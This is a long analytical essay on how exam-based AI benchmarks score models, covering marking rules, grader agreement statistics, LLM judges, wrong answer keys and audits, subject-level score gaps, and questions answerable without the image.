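On these figures, response length lowers GPT-5's score by less than a point on average, and the exam score is about 7 points below accuracy, not 26. In mathematics and physics the exam score is higher than accuracy, probably because credit for partly correct answers outweighs the penalties for bad working. Nearly all the loss is in chemistry and biology.

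Some of the published totals also disagree with the formula. On 200 questions that Wang and colleagues selected as easy to guess, GPT-5 scored 83.0 for outcome and 56.0 for process. The formula weights these equally, so the total should be 69.5, but the published total is 61.0. A fall in GPT-5's score is believable, since it often reached right answers through working that the panel judged faulty, but the size of the reported fall, from 79 to 53, is uncertain.

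### Accepted and rejected answers

Wang and colleagues had to write their own rules for judging open answers, but Japan's National Assessment of Academic Ability has detailed official rules. The education ministry, MEXT, has run the assessment since 2007 for all pupils in the last year of primary school and of middle school. The National Institute for Educational Policy Research (NIER) publishes each question with a "response-type" table, which sorts possible answers into numbered types and marks the types that count as correct.

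NIER's *令和7年度 全国学力・学習状況調査 解説資料 中学校 数学* (2025), the explanatory booklet for middle-school mathematics, uses two marks for correct answers. A double circle (◎) is for answers that meet every condition, and a single circle (○) is for those that meet the conditions essential to the question's purpose. Its tables also sort answers into numbered types, with 99 for answers that fit no other type and 0 for blanks. The tables are mainly meant to help teachers see where a pupil went wrong.

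One of the 2025 questions is about adding two consecutive multiples of 3, such as 6 and 9. It gives the sum as 3n + (3n + 3), rewritten as 2(3n + 1) + 1, and asks pupils to explain what kind of number this is. The table sorts the answers like this:

| Type | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The sum of two consecutive multiples of 3 is odd" | ◎ |
| 2 | "It is odd", without properly saying what is odd | ○ |
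| 3 | Another fact that follows from the rewritten expression, with the subject stated | ◎ |
| 4 | The same as type 3, but without properly stating the subject | ○ |
| 5 | A true fact about the sum that can't be read from the rewritten expression | Rejected |
| 6 | A false statement about the sum | Rejected |

An answer key that contained only the word "odd" would reject type 3 answers, which the examiners accept, and would give no reason for rejecting type 5. Type 5 presumably includes the statement that the sum is a multiple of 3. That statement is true, but it doesn't show that the pupil can interpret the expression, which is what the question tests.

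Other tables are stricter. MEXT's *解答類型【小学校国語】* (2025), the tables for primary-school Japanese, include an open question whose answer must meet several conditions. Examiners mark an answer that fails only the last condition as wrong, but they record it under its own type. Unlike LiveK12Bench, the assessment therefore gives no partial credit, although the type still shows how close the pupil came.

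*Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (Takami, Tateisi et al., 2026) converts the 2022 middle-school tables into machine-readable data. The benchmark has 44 questions in science, mathematics and Japanese, 24 of them open. For each question, it includes the conditions for a correct answer, the response types and the percentage of about 900,000 pupils who gave each type. In one mathematics question, pupils had to show that two even numbers that differ by 4 add up to a multiple of 4. The model answer simplifies the sum to 4(n + 1) and explains that this is a multiple of 4 because n + 1 is an integer. The full argument in that form was given by 20.0% of pupils, and 19.6% left the question blank.

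Takami and colleagues scored open answers with character-level F1, human raters and GPT-4o as a judge. Character-level F1 measures how many characters a response shares with the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. It doesn't use the official conditions, so it can score a wrong answer above a correct one. For the 2025 question about multiples of 3, the full reference answer has 21 characters in Japanese. A response that changes "odd" to "even" differs by one character and scores about 0.95, although it is wrong. The short answer "it is odd", which the examiners accept, scores about 0.44.

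The human raters, two of the paper's authors, judged the answers against the official conditions, accepted types and examples. On the ten open mathematics questions, they accepted 55% of GPT-4o's answers and 90% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's, but the models' overlap scores were fairly similar, at 0.492 and 0.542. Ten questions are too few for a precise comparison, and the official conditions still leave raters to judge, for example, whether a pupil has stated the subject of a sentence properly. Even so, the overlap scores reflected little of the 35-point difference in accepted answers.

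## Unreliable graders and wrong answer keys

A score can be wrong even when the marking rule is sensible, if the grader misapplies the rule or the answer key contains mistakes. Both problems matter most near the top of a leaderboard, where models are a point or two apart.

### Three ways to mark an answer

Most exam benchmarks use exact matching, in which a program finds the final answer in a model's response and compares it with the key. Its typical error is to reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, studied how often this happens on six sets of questions about photographs, documents and charts, none of them from exams. When one question asked which airline a jet belongs to, a model answered "Air France", but the program marked it wrong because the reference answer was "Airfrance". They had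 a language model recheck about 37,000 answers that the official scoring had rejected. It accepted 28 to 48% of those on questions about text in photographs, depending on the model that gave the answers, and 0 to 4% of those on machine-written chart questions, where most answers are numbers.

Multiple-choice questions should avoid this problem, but the grading program still has to find the letter the model chose. *JMMMU-Pro* (Miyai, Onohara and colleagues, 2025) describes how this step failed in JMMMU, a Japanese benchmark with 720 questions translated from MMMU. Recent reasoning models often discuss every option before choosing one, and the program sometimes picked up the wrong letter. When it found no letter, it chose an option at random, so a model that gave no answer could still get a mark. Miyai and colleagues changed the program to ignore lists of options and mark unreadable responses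 as wrong.

The second method is an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a response is correct, usually by comparing it with a reference answer. A judge can handle "Air France" and answers that appear within longer text. It can be very accurate on short answers. When Ye and colleagues checked their judge against people on 570 rejected answers, people agreed with 97.6% of its acceptances.

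Longer answers are harder to judge. Perš, Muhovič and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on a handwritten quiz from a class of about 15 students. The models' marks differed from the lecturer's by about 8 points on average. Without the lecturer's reference solution, the models were systematically too generous. In rare cases during development, a model invented an answer where the student had left a blank, so the researchers added a step to check whether there was anything to mark.

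Human examiners can recognise a valid argument that nobody anticipated, but they are slow and expensive, disagree with each other, and make mistakes, especially after marking hundreds of scripts. Benchmark builders therefore mostly use people to check a sample of the marks that a program or an LLM judge has given.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest check on two markers is raw agreement, the share of answers to which they give the same mark. Raw agreement can be misleading, because two markers who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

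kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

The Japanese assessment study by Takami and colleagues has a good example. Two human raters marked ten open mathematics answers from GPT-4o and ten from GPT-5. They agreed on seven out of ten both times, but kappa was 0.40 for GPT-4o's answers and 0.00 for GPT-5's. The published percentages fit only these counts:

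| | GPT-4o's answers | GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters accepted | 4 | 7 |
| Only one rater accepted | 3 | 3 |
| Both raters rejected | 3 | 0 |
| Total accepted by each rater | 6 and 5 | 10 and 7 |
| Raw agreement | 70% | 70% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 70% |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.00 |

For GPT-4o, the chance that both raters accept an answer is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, and the chance that both reject it is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is (70 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.40. For GPT-5, one rater accepted everything, so observed agreement and chance agreement both equal the other rater's acceptance rate, 70%, and kappa is zero.

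Ten mostly good answers can't show whether the raters can tell good answers from bad ones, so this zero doesn't mean that they marked at random. The three disagreements still matter, because one rater gave GPT-5 100% and the other gave it 70%. The published score of 85% is the average.

For questions with many marks, researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement in proportion to the square of its size, so a difference of four marks counts sixteen times as much as a difference of one.

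Correlation measures how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It ignores constant differences, so a judge that scored every model 20 points lower than human markers did would correlate perfectly with them despite getting every score wrong.

### GPT-4o as a judge

Takami and colleagues also had GPT-4o mark the open answers of 11 models, including its own. The correlation with human marks was 0.90 in science, 0.60 in mathematics and about zero in Japanese. These correlations compare the 11 models' average scores in each subject, so they show whether GPT-4o ranks models as people do, not whether it marks individual answers correctly.

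In science, GPT-4o ranked the models well but marked them too harshly. It scored nine of the 11 models lower than the human raters did, and its average score was 46%, against the raters' 56%. GPT-5 got 75% from the raters and 50% from GPT-4o. There were only ten open questions, so that gap comes from two or three answers. One rater accepted eight of GPT-5's answers, the other accepted seven, and GPT-4o accepted five.

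In mathematics, using GPT-4o as the judge also changed the ranking. Human raters gave GPT-5 85% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 55%, while GPT-4o gave them 60% and 80%.

We can learn very little from the result in Japanese, because there were only four open questions and the human raters gave eight of the 11 models the same score, 25%. The human scores varied too little for a useful correlation with the judge's scores, and Takami and colleagues say that the figure isn't meaningful. They recommend extra human checks before anyone relies on an LLM judge for these questions.

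### Newer models as examiners

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models have done better in larger studies, though these studies had them grade students' answers. Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, collected 32,534 answers to mock versions of GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. The answers cover 328 questions in English, mathematics and the three sciences, and 15% include handwriting. Two qualified examiners marked each answer independently.

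Each model got the question, the mark scheme, the student's answer and a one-line instruction, with its reasoning switched off or at the lowest setting. Fox and colleagues then compared quadratic weighted kappa between the two examiners with the average kappa between a model and each examiner:

| Subject | Examiner with examiner | Best model with examiners | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.65 | 0.75 | GPT-5.5 |
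| Mathematics | 0.84 | 0.86 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Sciences | 0.69 | 0.74 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

A model can agree with the examiners more than they agree with each other, because a comparison between two examiners includes the random errors of both, while a very consistent marker adds little error of its own. If the examiners' errors are independent and equally large, a marker who always gave the ideal mark would reach a kappa of about 0.8 in English and the sciences and 0.9 in mathematics. On that assumption, the best models mark better than a second examiner but not perfectly.

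The results probably make the models look slightly better at marking than they are. Fox and colleagues picked the best model in each subject after seeing the results, and they work for Medly AI, the company that produced the mock exams. The English figures also rest on eight questions. Still, most of the models tested marked mathematics and science about as consistently as a second examiner, so the result doesn't depend on picking the best one.

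*Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Schaus and Ronval, 2026) covers 1,752 handwritten copies of the four papers in the June 2026 mathematics entrance test for civil engineering courses in French-speaking Belgium. Gemini 3.8 Flash decided whether each answer met each criterion on a list, and a program added up the points. The totals correlated with the official marks at 0.92 to 0.97, and the average difference was 4.7 to 7.1% of the maximum mark.

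These results are strong, but the disagreements would still matter to candidates. With a pass mark of 50%, the model and the human graders made the same pass-or-fail decision on about 85% of copies in trigonometry and 92% in geometry. Nearly all the disagreements were on copies within 1.5 points of the pass mark.

Human graders' mistakes caused some of the largest differences. Graders awarded marks by clicking items in a software program, and the item for a fully correct answer was sometimes next to the one for no answer, so a few blank responses got full marks. Students who lost marks by mistake usually noticed when they reviewed their copies, but those who gained marks had no reason to complain, so these errors stayed in the official data.

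Schaus and Ronval also ran Gemini four times on the same geometry copies, and the scores differed by only 1.4% of the maximum on average. The scores could still be inaccurate, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Schaus and Ronval report no comparison between two human graders, so it is unclear how much of the remaining difference is the model's error. Schaus develops the grading software used in the study.

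A model that marks students' scripts accurately may be less accurate at marking other models' answers. Students' wrong answers often look wrong, but a model's can be fluent, complete and well laid out. Schaus and Ronval saw a related weakness in GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with downloadable weights, which tended to credit steps in long calculus derivations that merely resembled the right formula. Its marks on the calculus exam were too high by 9.7% of the maximum, although they still correlated with the human marks at 0.87.

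### How wrong keys get into a benchmark

Even a perfect grader will give the wrong score if the answer key is wrong. LLM judges don't solve this, since they normally treat the reference answer as correct.

An examining body can publish a wrong answer or set a question with two defensible answers, and a benchmark may keep the old key after the body corrects it. Other errors come from unofficial sources, such as the coaching-institute answers used for JEE Advanced. Benchmark builders can add more when they copy answers, transcribe options or crop figures. Dang and colleagues built a review tool that lets reviewers flag bad crops for repair.

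Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Information Density Principle for MLLM Benchmarks*, sort faulty multiple-choice questions into three types. In the first, the keyed option is right but so is another. In the second, the keyed option is wrong and another is right. In the third, no option is right. Only the second type can be fixed by simply changing the key. The other two have to be rewritten or dropped.

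### How audits find them

Checking every question by hand takes a lot of work, so auditors usually start with the questions that models get wrong. These are a sensible place to look because a wrong answer key makes right answers look like mistakes. Li and colleagues had experts review the questions that three strong models did poorly on.

Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, identified possibly wrong answer keys without any new annotation by looking for questions on which several models agree with each other but not with the key. They tested this on MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions that its builders chose because they seemed to require the image, using saved answers from InternVL3-8B, Ristretto-3B and GPT-5 nano. On 134 questions (8.9%), every readable answer was the same option, and it differed from the key. All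 three models gave a readable answer on 117 of these questions, and only two did on the other 17.

The 134 questions are only suspected of having wrong answer keys, because models tend to make the same mistakes. When two of these models were both wrong according to the key, they chose the same wrong option 64 to 74% of the time, compared with 26 to 27% after the researchers shuffled the answers between questions. Three models can therefore easily agree on a wrong answer, for instance because they all misread the same small detail in a picture. The suspect questions were most common in the perception categories (14.4% of the fine-grained perception questions) and least common in mathematics and reasoning (4.4 to 6.8%). This pattern would fit shared misreading as well as careless labelling.

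Wrong keys also inflate the 64 to 74% figure. If two models give the right answer to a question with a wrong key, they count as making the same mistake. Someone therefore has to look at the questions to tell shared errors from bad keys. Degtiarev and colleagues point out that the 8.9% is of the same order as the error rate Li and colleagues found in MMStar using human experts. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the two teams would flag the same questions.

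A consensus audit can also fail because of bugs in its own code. An early version of Degtiarev and colleagues' program copied answers from the key into the models' answers. This hid most of the conflicts, so the program found only 12 suspects instead of 134.

Audits that start from a model's apparent mistakes are also biased, because they miss questions on which a wrong answer matched a wrong key. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a benchmark about long documents, is based on a review of questions that one system answered confidently but scored zero on. The corrections can therefore raise that system's score but not lower it. The reviewers acknowledge that they haven't measured the overall error rate, and they left about 95 disputed answers unchanged because they couldn't prove the key wrong.

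A random sample would avoid this bias. If 5% of the keys were wrong, checking 300 randomly chosen questions would usually give an estimate within about 2.5 percentage points of the truth.

### What is known about MMMU

Nobody appears to have published a full human re-annotation of MMMU. The closest substitute is an automated check of MMMU-Pro, its harder revision. For *DatBench* (2026), DatologyAI ran 27 small models on 33 datasets, then had GPT-5.2 check every question that all the models got wrong, with the reference answer in view. DatologyAI discarded the 24.3% of MMMU-Pro questions that GPT-5.2 judged ambiguous, wrongly labelled or too blurry to answer.

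This doesn't mean that a quarter of the keys are wrong. If they were, a model that always gave the true answer would score about 76%, but Claude Fable 5.1 scores 90.64% on MMMU-Pro. Unless it learned the wrong answers in training or often made the same mistakes as the key, most of the discarded questions must have keyed answers that a strong model can work out. Some are probably hard, and the DatologyAI team accepts that GPT-5.2 may mistake specialised reasoning for a fault in the question.

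The same argument applies to MMMU itself. Qwen 3.6 Plus matches the key on 86% of the validation set, so probably no more than about 14% of the keys are wrong.

Published corrections to individual questions have been rare. Miyai and colleagues corrected two of JMMMU's 1,320 questions, one of them an agriculture question from the part translated from MMMU. They don't describe a systematic search, so the benchmark may have contained more errors.

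A consensus audit of MMMU would take little work. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMMU_DEV_VAL* page provides recorded model answers to 1,050 MMMU questions, and reviewers would need to read only the questions where strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key.

### What wrong keys do to scores

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the answer keys in MMMU's validation set are wrong, or 45 of the 900. A model that answered every question correctly would score 95%. A model that scored 86% would have lost 126 marks, but up to 45 of those could be for right answers, so its real error rate could be as low as 9% instead of 14%.

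Wrong keys have a smaller effect on the gap between two models. If a model's mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it occasionally gains a mark by choosing the wrong option that the key lists as correct. A true gap of 10 points would then be measured as about 9.3 points. Ye and colleagues found something similar for faulty marking. On three of their six question sets, accepting the valid answers that the program had rejected raised scores by an average of 2.4 to 9.2 points. This was more than the smallest gaps between adjacent models in the ranking (0.3 to 1.4 points), but the order of the four models changed only twice, each time because two adjacent models swapped places.

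Small effects can decide the order of the top models. If the 45 faulty questions each have two defensible options and the key lists only one, a strong model's choice between them is close to random. This alone would typically put two equally good models about five questions, or 0.5 points, apart. GPT-5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus are 0.6 points apart on MMMU.

If reviewers showed that 5% of the answers in the key were plainly wrong, a score above 95% would be a warning sign, because a model could reach it only by matching some of the wrong answers. It could match a few by chance, but a model that matched many of them would probably have seen the key in training.

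## What scores by subject group show

Most benchmark papers also give separate scores for groups of related subjects, such as science or the humanities. Each group contains far fewer questions than the whole benchmark, so a few lucky guesses or errors in the answer key change its score much more than they change the total.

Readers want scores by subject because a chemistry teacher can learn very little about a model's chemistry from a total of 86%. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of multimodal benchmarks, describes MMMU's scores by discipline as a way to profile strengths and weaknesses. But exam questions in different subjects also differ in format, figures and difficulty, and any of these can produce a gap between two scores. Readers who conclude from such a gap that a model is, for example, "strong in science, weak in art" are assuming that the subject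 caused it.

### How benchmarks group and average questions

Yue and colleagues sorted MMMU's questions into six disciplines: art and design, business, science, health and medicine, humanities and social science, and technology and engineering. These divide into 30 subjects and 183 subfields. CMMMU has the same six disciplines and also 30 subjects, which makes Chinese and English results easier to compare. Kim and colleagues sorted EuraGovExam's questions into 17 domains that reflect what civil-service exams cover, so they include law and public administration as well as physics and philosophy.

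MMMU's usual overall score weights every question equally. Its validation set has 30 questions per subject, so averaging the 30 subject scores gives the same result. Averaging the six discipline scores gives a different result, because technology and engineering has seven subjects and art and design has four.

*TorchUMM* (2026) describes software for evaluating models that both interpret and generate images. It includes discipline scores for Janus-Pro, a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The counts below are derived from the number of subjects in each discipline.

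| Discipline | Questions | Correct | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art and design | 120 | 61 | 50.8 |
| Humanities and social science | 120 | 60 | 50.0 |
| Health and medicine | 150 | 62 | 41.3 |
| Business | 150 | 57 | 38.0 |
| Technology and engineering | 210 | 74 | 35.2 |
| Science | 150 | 52 | 34.7 |
| All questions | 900 | 366 | 40.7 |

The plain average of the six disciplines is 41.7%, one point above the usual total.

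On EuraGovExam, the ranking of two models can depend on how scores are averaged. GPT-5.2 leads Gemini 3 Pro by 69.9% to 68.5% when every question counts equally, and trails it by 69.4% to 72.8% when each of the five regions counts equally. The benchmark has several times as many Japanese questions as Taiwanese ones, and Gemini 3 Pro does very badly on the Japanese questions and very well on the Taiwanese ones. But in *ScienceArena* (2026), a set of recent science olympiad papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro comes first in physics whether each exam counts equally or in proportion to its marks.

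### MMMU: paintings and circuits

Janus-Pro's pattern of scores across subject groups is typical of published results. *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (2026) also found that business, science, and technology and engineering were harder for models than art and design on MMMU's validation set. A reader might conclude that models understand art better than engineering.

The scores for single subjects suggest that the type of image is a better explanation. *Revisit What You See* (2025) reports that one model scored 88% in art theory, 44% in music and 30% in electronics. MMMU counts music as art and design, so a general strength in art should have raised the music score too. On MMMU's website, Yue and colleagues report that the models they tested in 2023 did relatively well on photographs and paintings, which are common in training data, and scored close to chance on some rarer types,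 such as sheet music, geometric shapes and chemical structures.

A model's relative scores across subjects also depend on the prompt. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared prompting GPT-4o to answer directly with prompting it to reason step by step on the same questions. Step-by-step prompting raised its score by 14.5 points in technology and engineering, 8.2 in science and only 1.6 in art and design, which shifted the gap between engineering and art by about 13 points. Most current models reason at length by default, so older results by subject may no longer apply to them.

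Few published score breakdowns by subject cover the strongest models. Vals AI lists 93 models on MMMU-Pro but gives only a total score for each. Even a full breakdown would reveal little about the leader, Claude Fable 5.1, because it got only about 162 of the 1,730 questions wrong, or five or six per subject on average. Some of those mistakes are probably due to errors in the questions or the answer key.

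### LiveK12Bench: one model, two profiles

In LiveK12Bench, how well a model appears to do in biology depends on the score used. Claude Opus 4.6 is most accurate in biology, at 88.0%, compared with 87.2% in mathematics. But its exam score, which weights questions by marks and deducts marks for faulty working, is 74.1 in biology and 90.0 in mathematics.

Of the 12 models that Wang and colleagues tested, 11 were more accurate in biology than in physics, but 11 had a lower exam score in biology than in physics. Wang and colleagues write that all the models do worse in chemistry and biology than in mathematics and physics, which is nearly true of the exam scores but false of accuracy.

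The next table shows where Claude Opus 4.6 gains and loses. The question shares are for the whole benchmark, while the scores are from its March batch.

| Subject | Multiple-choice questions (%) | Questions with figures (%) | Accuracy (%) | Marks for correct parts (%) | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 58 | 20 | 87.2 | 92 | 90.0 |
| Physics | 69 | 84 | 79.1 | 87 | 83.7 |
| Chemistry | 79 | 55 | 77.0 | 80 | 71.1 |
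| Biology | 81 | 58 | 88.0 | 85 | 74.1 |

The marks for correct parts are estimates. Wang and colleagues publish a score for the working and an exam score, which is the average of the working score and the marks for correct parts, so the marks can be calculated from those two scores. The published table has at least one error, because this calculation gives Qwen3-VL-32B 108% of the marks in chemistry.

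Claude's mathematics score is about 5 points higher when measured by marks instead of accuracy, while its biology score is about 3 points lower. In mathematics, 27% of the questions are open-ended, and credit for correct parts helps a model that gets most of a long question right. Only 19% of the biology questions are open-ended, but each is worth more marks than the others. If they averaged 12 marks and the others 5, they would make up about 35% of the biology marks. Wang and colleagues note that these long questions often include several images and sub-questions. A model can therefore score well on accuracy by getting most of the multiple-choice questions right, and still lose many marks on a few long questions.

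Deductions for faulty working lowered Claude's score by about 2 points in mathematics and 10 in biology. Claude may reason worse in biology, but the marking rule would produce some of this difference anyway. It deducts a fixed amount for each type of error, which removes a larger proportion of the marks on questions worth few marks. Most of these are multiple-choice, and biology has the largest share of multiple-choice questions, so the same rate of faulty working lowers its score more. Separating the two explanations would require counting how often the working contains an error in each subject.

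Figures alone don't explain the low biology scores. Physics has the largest share of questions with figures, but Claude's exam score is nearly 10 points higher in physics than in biology.

Claude's accuracy is 0.8 points higher in biology than in mathematics, but this difference is also too small to be meaningful because its standard error is at least 2 points. The model appears to be about equally accurate in both subjects.

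### EuraGovExam: subject or country?

Every EuraGovExam question has both a domain and a region, so Kim and colleagues could compare how much scores vary with each. For each of 28 models, they calculated the variance of its five regional scores and the variance of its 17 domain scores. The regional variance averaged 160.5 and the domain variance 64.2, a ratio of 2.5. These averages correspond to a typical standard deviation of about 13 points across regions and about 8 across domains.

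The domains ranked in a similar order across models. Philosophy, psychology and language were easy, and earth science, geography and law were hard. GPT-5 scored 95.0% in psychology and 70.7% in geography, but its scores varied just as widely by region, from 94.8% for Taiwan to 68.4% for India.

The two effects are hard to separate, because the regions contributed different mixes of subjects. Scores in physics, for example, closely follow scores on Japanese questions:

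| Model | All questions (%) | Physics (%) | Japanese questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 88.0 | 87.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.3 | 63.5 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.5 | 28.9 | 29.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.3 | 51.7 | 45.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25.9 | 5.7 | 7.1 |

The most likely explanation is that most of the physics questions are Japanese. Gemini 3 Pro isn't bad at physics, since it had the highest physics accuracy of the 12 models on LiveK12Bench, at 86.2%.

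Kim and colleagues attribute the low Japanese scores to vertical text, mixed scripts and dense layouts. This can't fully explain Gemini 3 Pro's low score, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model from the same company, scored 87.6% on the same scans, and the newer model probably did not lose the ability to read Japanese. The scoring program marks a response wrong if it lacks a final line in the required format, and all the models have the same limit on response length. Cut-off or badly formatted responses could therefore have caused much of the drop, and reading a sample of them would show whether they did.

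Difficulty also varies by region. India supplied 30 of the 50 questions that every model got wrong, and Taiwan supplied none. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that regions differ in subject mix and difficulty. They mention a two-way analysis of variance, which estimates the effects of region and domain together, but give no figures from it. Their data show that regional scores vary more than domain scores, but they do not establish that script is the reason.

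### When figures explain the gap

A gap between subject scores may reflect the format of the questions rather than the subject. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad, 2026) reports how four models scored on 433 multiple-choice questions in electrical and computer engineering, each given in Persian and in English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.9% in computer engineering and 63.7% in electrical engineering. Figures may explain some of this gap, since 61% of the electrical questions have one, compared with 23% of the computer questions.

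| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Computer engineering (%) | Electrical engineering (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions without figures | 83.9 | 80.1 |
| Questions with figures | 54.3 | 53.1 |
| All questions | 76.9 | 63.7 |

If electrical engineering had the same share of figure questions as computer engineering, Claude would have scored 0.765 × 80.1 + 0.235 × 53.1, or about 73.8%, in electrical engineering. The gap between the two subjects would shrink from 13 points to 3. For Grok 4, the same adjustment would change electrical engineering's 8-point deficit to a lead of less than one point.

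Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad reach the same conclusion with a statistical model of all four systems. Before the adjustment for figures, the odds of a right answer in electrical engineering were 0.70 times those in computer engineering. After the adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.10 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.56), so the data show no difference between the subjects.

The size of the figure effect is less certain. The models were run through Perplexity's website, where web search may have been active, and a plain-text question is easier to look up than a circuit diagram. Search could have widened the gap between questions with and without figures, but that is no reason to attribute the gap to the subject.

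The score adjusted for figures is better evidence of what Claude knows about electrical engineering, while the raw score is better evidence of how it would do in the exam, which requires reading circuits. The electronics score cannot be adjusted because all 38 questions have figures.

### Options, difficulty, language and age

Guessing can also help more in some subject groups than in others, though this matters little for strong models. In LiveK12Bench, a larger share of questions are multiple-choice in biology than in mathematics, but for a model that solves 80% of the questions, guessing would add only about one point more in biology.

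Subjects may also differ in how hard they are for people. In the Japanese school assessment that Takami and colleagues turned into a benchmark, pupils averaged 49.7% in science and 69.3% in Japanese, so a model that scored 60% in both would be above the pupils' average in science and below it in Japanese.

The effect of language depends on the input format. The Iranian study gave models the questions as text, and no model's accuracy differed detectably between Persian and English. EuraGovExam gives them scanned pages, where the language also determines the script and layout a model has to read.

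The age of the exam papers can also change how a model's scores differ between subjects. Wang and colleagues also tested five models on 358 questions from around June 2025. GPT-5's exam score on these was 7.9 points higher in mathematics than on the 2026 papers, but only 1.8 points higher in biology. Its mathematics score was therefore 38 points above its biology score on the older questions, compared with 32 points on the 2026 papers.

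### Three right out of four

The Japanese benchmark has only four multiple-choice questions in mathematics. GPT-5 got three right and GPT-4o got all four, so their published scores are 75% and 100%. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4o when human raters marked the ten open questions.

A confidence interval shows how little four questions can establish. It treats them as a random sample from a large pool of similar questions and gives a range of plausible scores on that pool. The simplest formula breaks down here, because its upper limit for three out of four is 117%. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For a share p of n questions, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

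(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.75 and n = 4, the 95% Wilson interval is (0.750 + 0.480 ± 0.641) / 1.960, or about 30% to 95%. The interval for GPT-4o's perfect score is 51% to 100%. The two intervals overlap so much that the scores give almost no evidence of which model is better at mathematics.

MMMU's validation set has 30 questions per subject, which is still too few for most comparisons between subjects. At a score near 80%, the margin of error is about 14 points, and two subjects would have to differ by about 20 points for the gap to be statistically significant. The 30 subjects also form 435 pairs. If a model were equally good at every subject, about 22 of those pairs would still appear to differ at the usual 5% level.

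Striking results are even easier to find in narrower topics. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), which looks for cases where smaller models beat larger ones, reports that one model outscored another more than six times its size by 34.5 points in mechanics of materials, a difference of ten questions out of 29. The gap may be real, but anyone who searches 183 subfields for large gaps will find some that arose by chance.

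### What a claim about a subject needs

A benchmark needs at least 120 questions per subject to detect a 10-point gap between two subjects with scores near 80%. Papers should therefore report the number of questions and a confidence interval with each subject score.

A benchmark should publish scores for each combination of subject and format. LiveK12Bench has enough questions for this. Its smallest combination, physics without figures, has 65 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points at a score near 80%. EuraGovExam's 8,000 questions average 94 per combination of region and domain, but many combinations are probably almost empty. A gap between subjects isn't good evidence of a weakness in the lower-scoring subject if it disappears within each format, or reverses when models are scored by accuracy instead of marks.

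Comparing two models on the same questions is safer than comparing one model's scores in two subjects, because the difficulty and format are the same for both models. But a model's lead in a subject may still come from something other than skill in that subject. Gemini 3 Pro beats Claude Opus 4.6 by 7.1 points in LiveK12Bench physics and by 1.1 in mathematics. Gemini may be better at physics, or it may be better at reading figures, which appear in 84% of the physics questions. The second explanation is plausible because, in the Iranian study, figures lowered GPT-5's score by 11 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 29.

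A model can be weak in a subject for several reasons, even when the weakness is measured well. *DRVEXO-4B-Unified* (2026), which reports MMMU scores for a small model, warns that failures of perception, knowledge and reasoning can't be told apart by subject label. For a question like MMMU's transistor circuit, writing the resistances and voltages into the text would show whether the model had trouble reading the diagram.

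## Questions that can be answered without the image

Exam questions often include an image that a well-prepared candidate doesn't need. Researchers check how often models can also answer without the image by doing a blind run, in which a model gets only the question and any answer options. If the model still scores well above chance, part of its score with images isn't evidence that it can interpret them.

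A model that isn't shown the image can't work out the answer to MMMU's transistor question, because the values it needs are in the diagram. Many other questions include more useful information in their text.

### Four ways to answer without looking

Sometimes the text repeats what the picture shows. Suppose a geometry question includes a drawing of a right-angled triangle and asks for the longest side. If the text also says that the triangle is right-angled and that its two shorter sides are 6 cm and 8 cm, a model can work out the answer, 10 cm, without the drawing.

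Subject knowledge can also be enough. A biology question might show a photograph of a leaf and ask which pigment makes it green. Anyone who has studied plants can answer "chlorophyll" without looking at the photograph.

In a multiple-choice question, the wrong options may be implausible. For example, a question might show a graph of a boy's height from age 5 to 15 and ask for his height at 10, with the options 14 cm, 139 cm, 390 cm and 1,390 cm. Only 139 cm is a possible height for a child.

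The form of the options can also reveal the answer. If the text under a picture reads "This machine is an" and the options are "lever", "pulley", "screw" and "inclined plane", only the last fits the grammar. Length is a subtler clue, because question writers tend to add detail to the correct option to make it strictly true. A question about part of the heart might offer "a vein", "an artery", "a muscle" and "the valve that stops blood flowing back into the left atrium".

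Answer leakage occurs when something inside an item, such as its wording, options or image, lets a model find the answer without the intended reasoning. A model may also have memorised the answer in training. Testing it without the image doesn't show whether it memorised the answer or found it another way.

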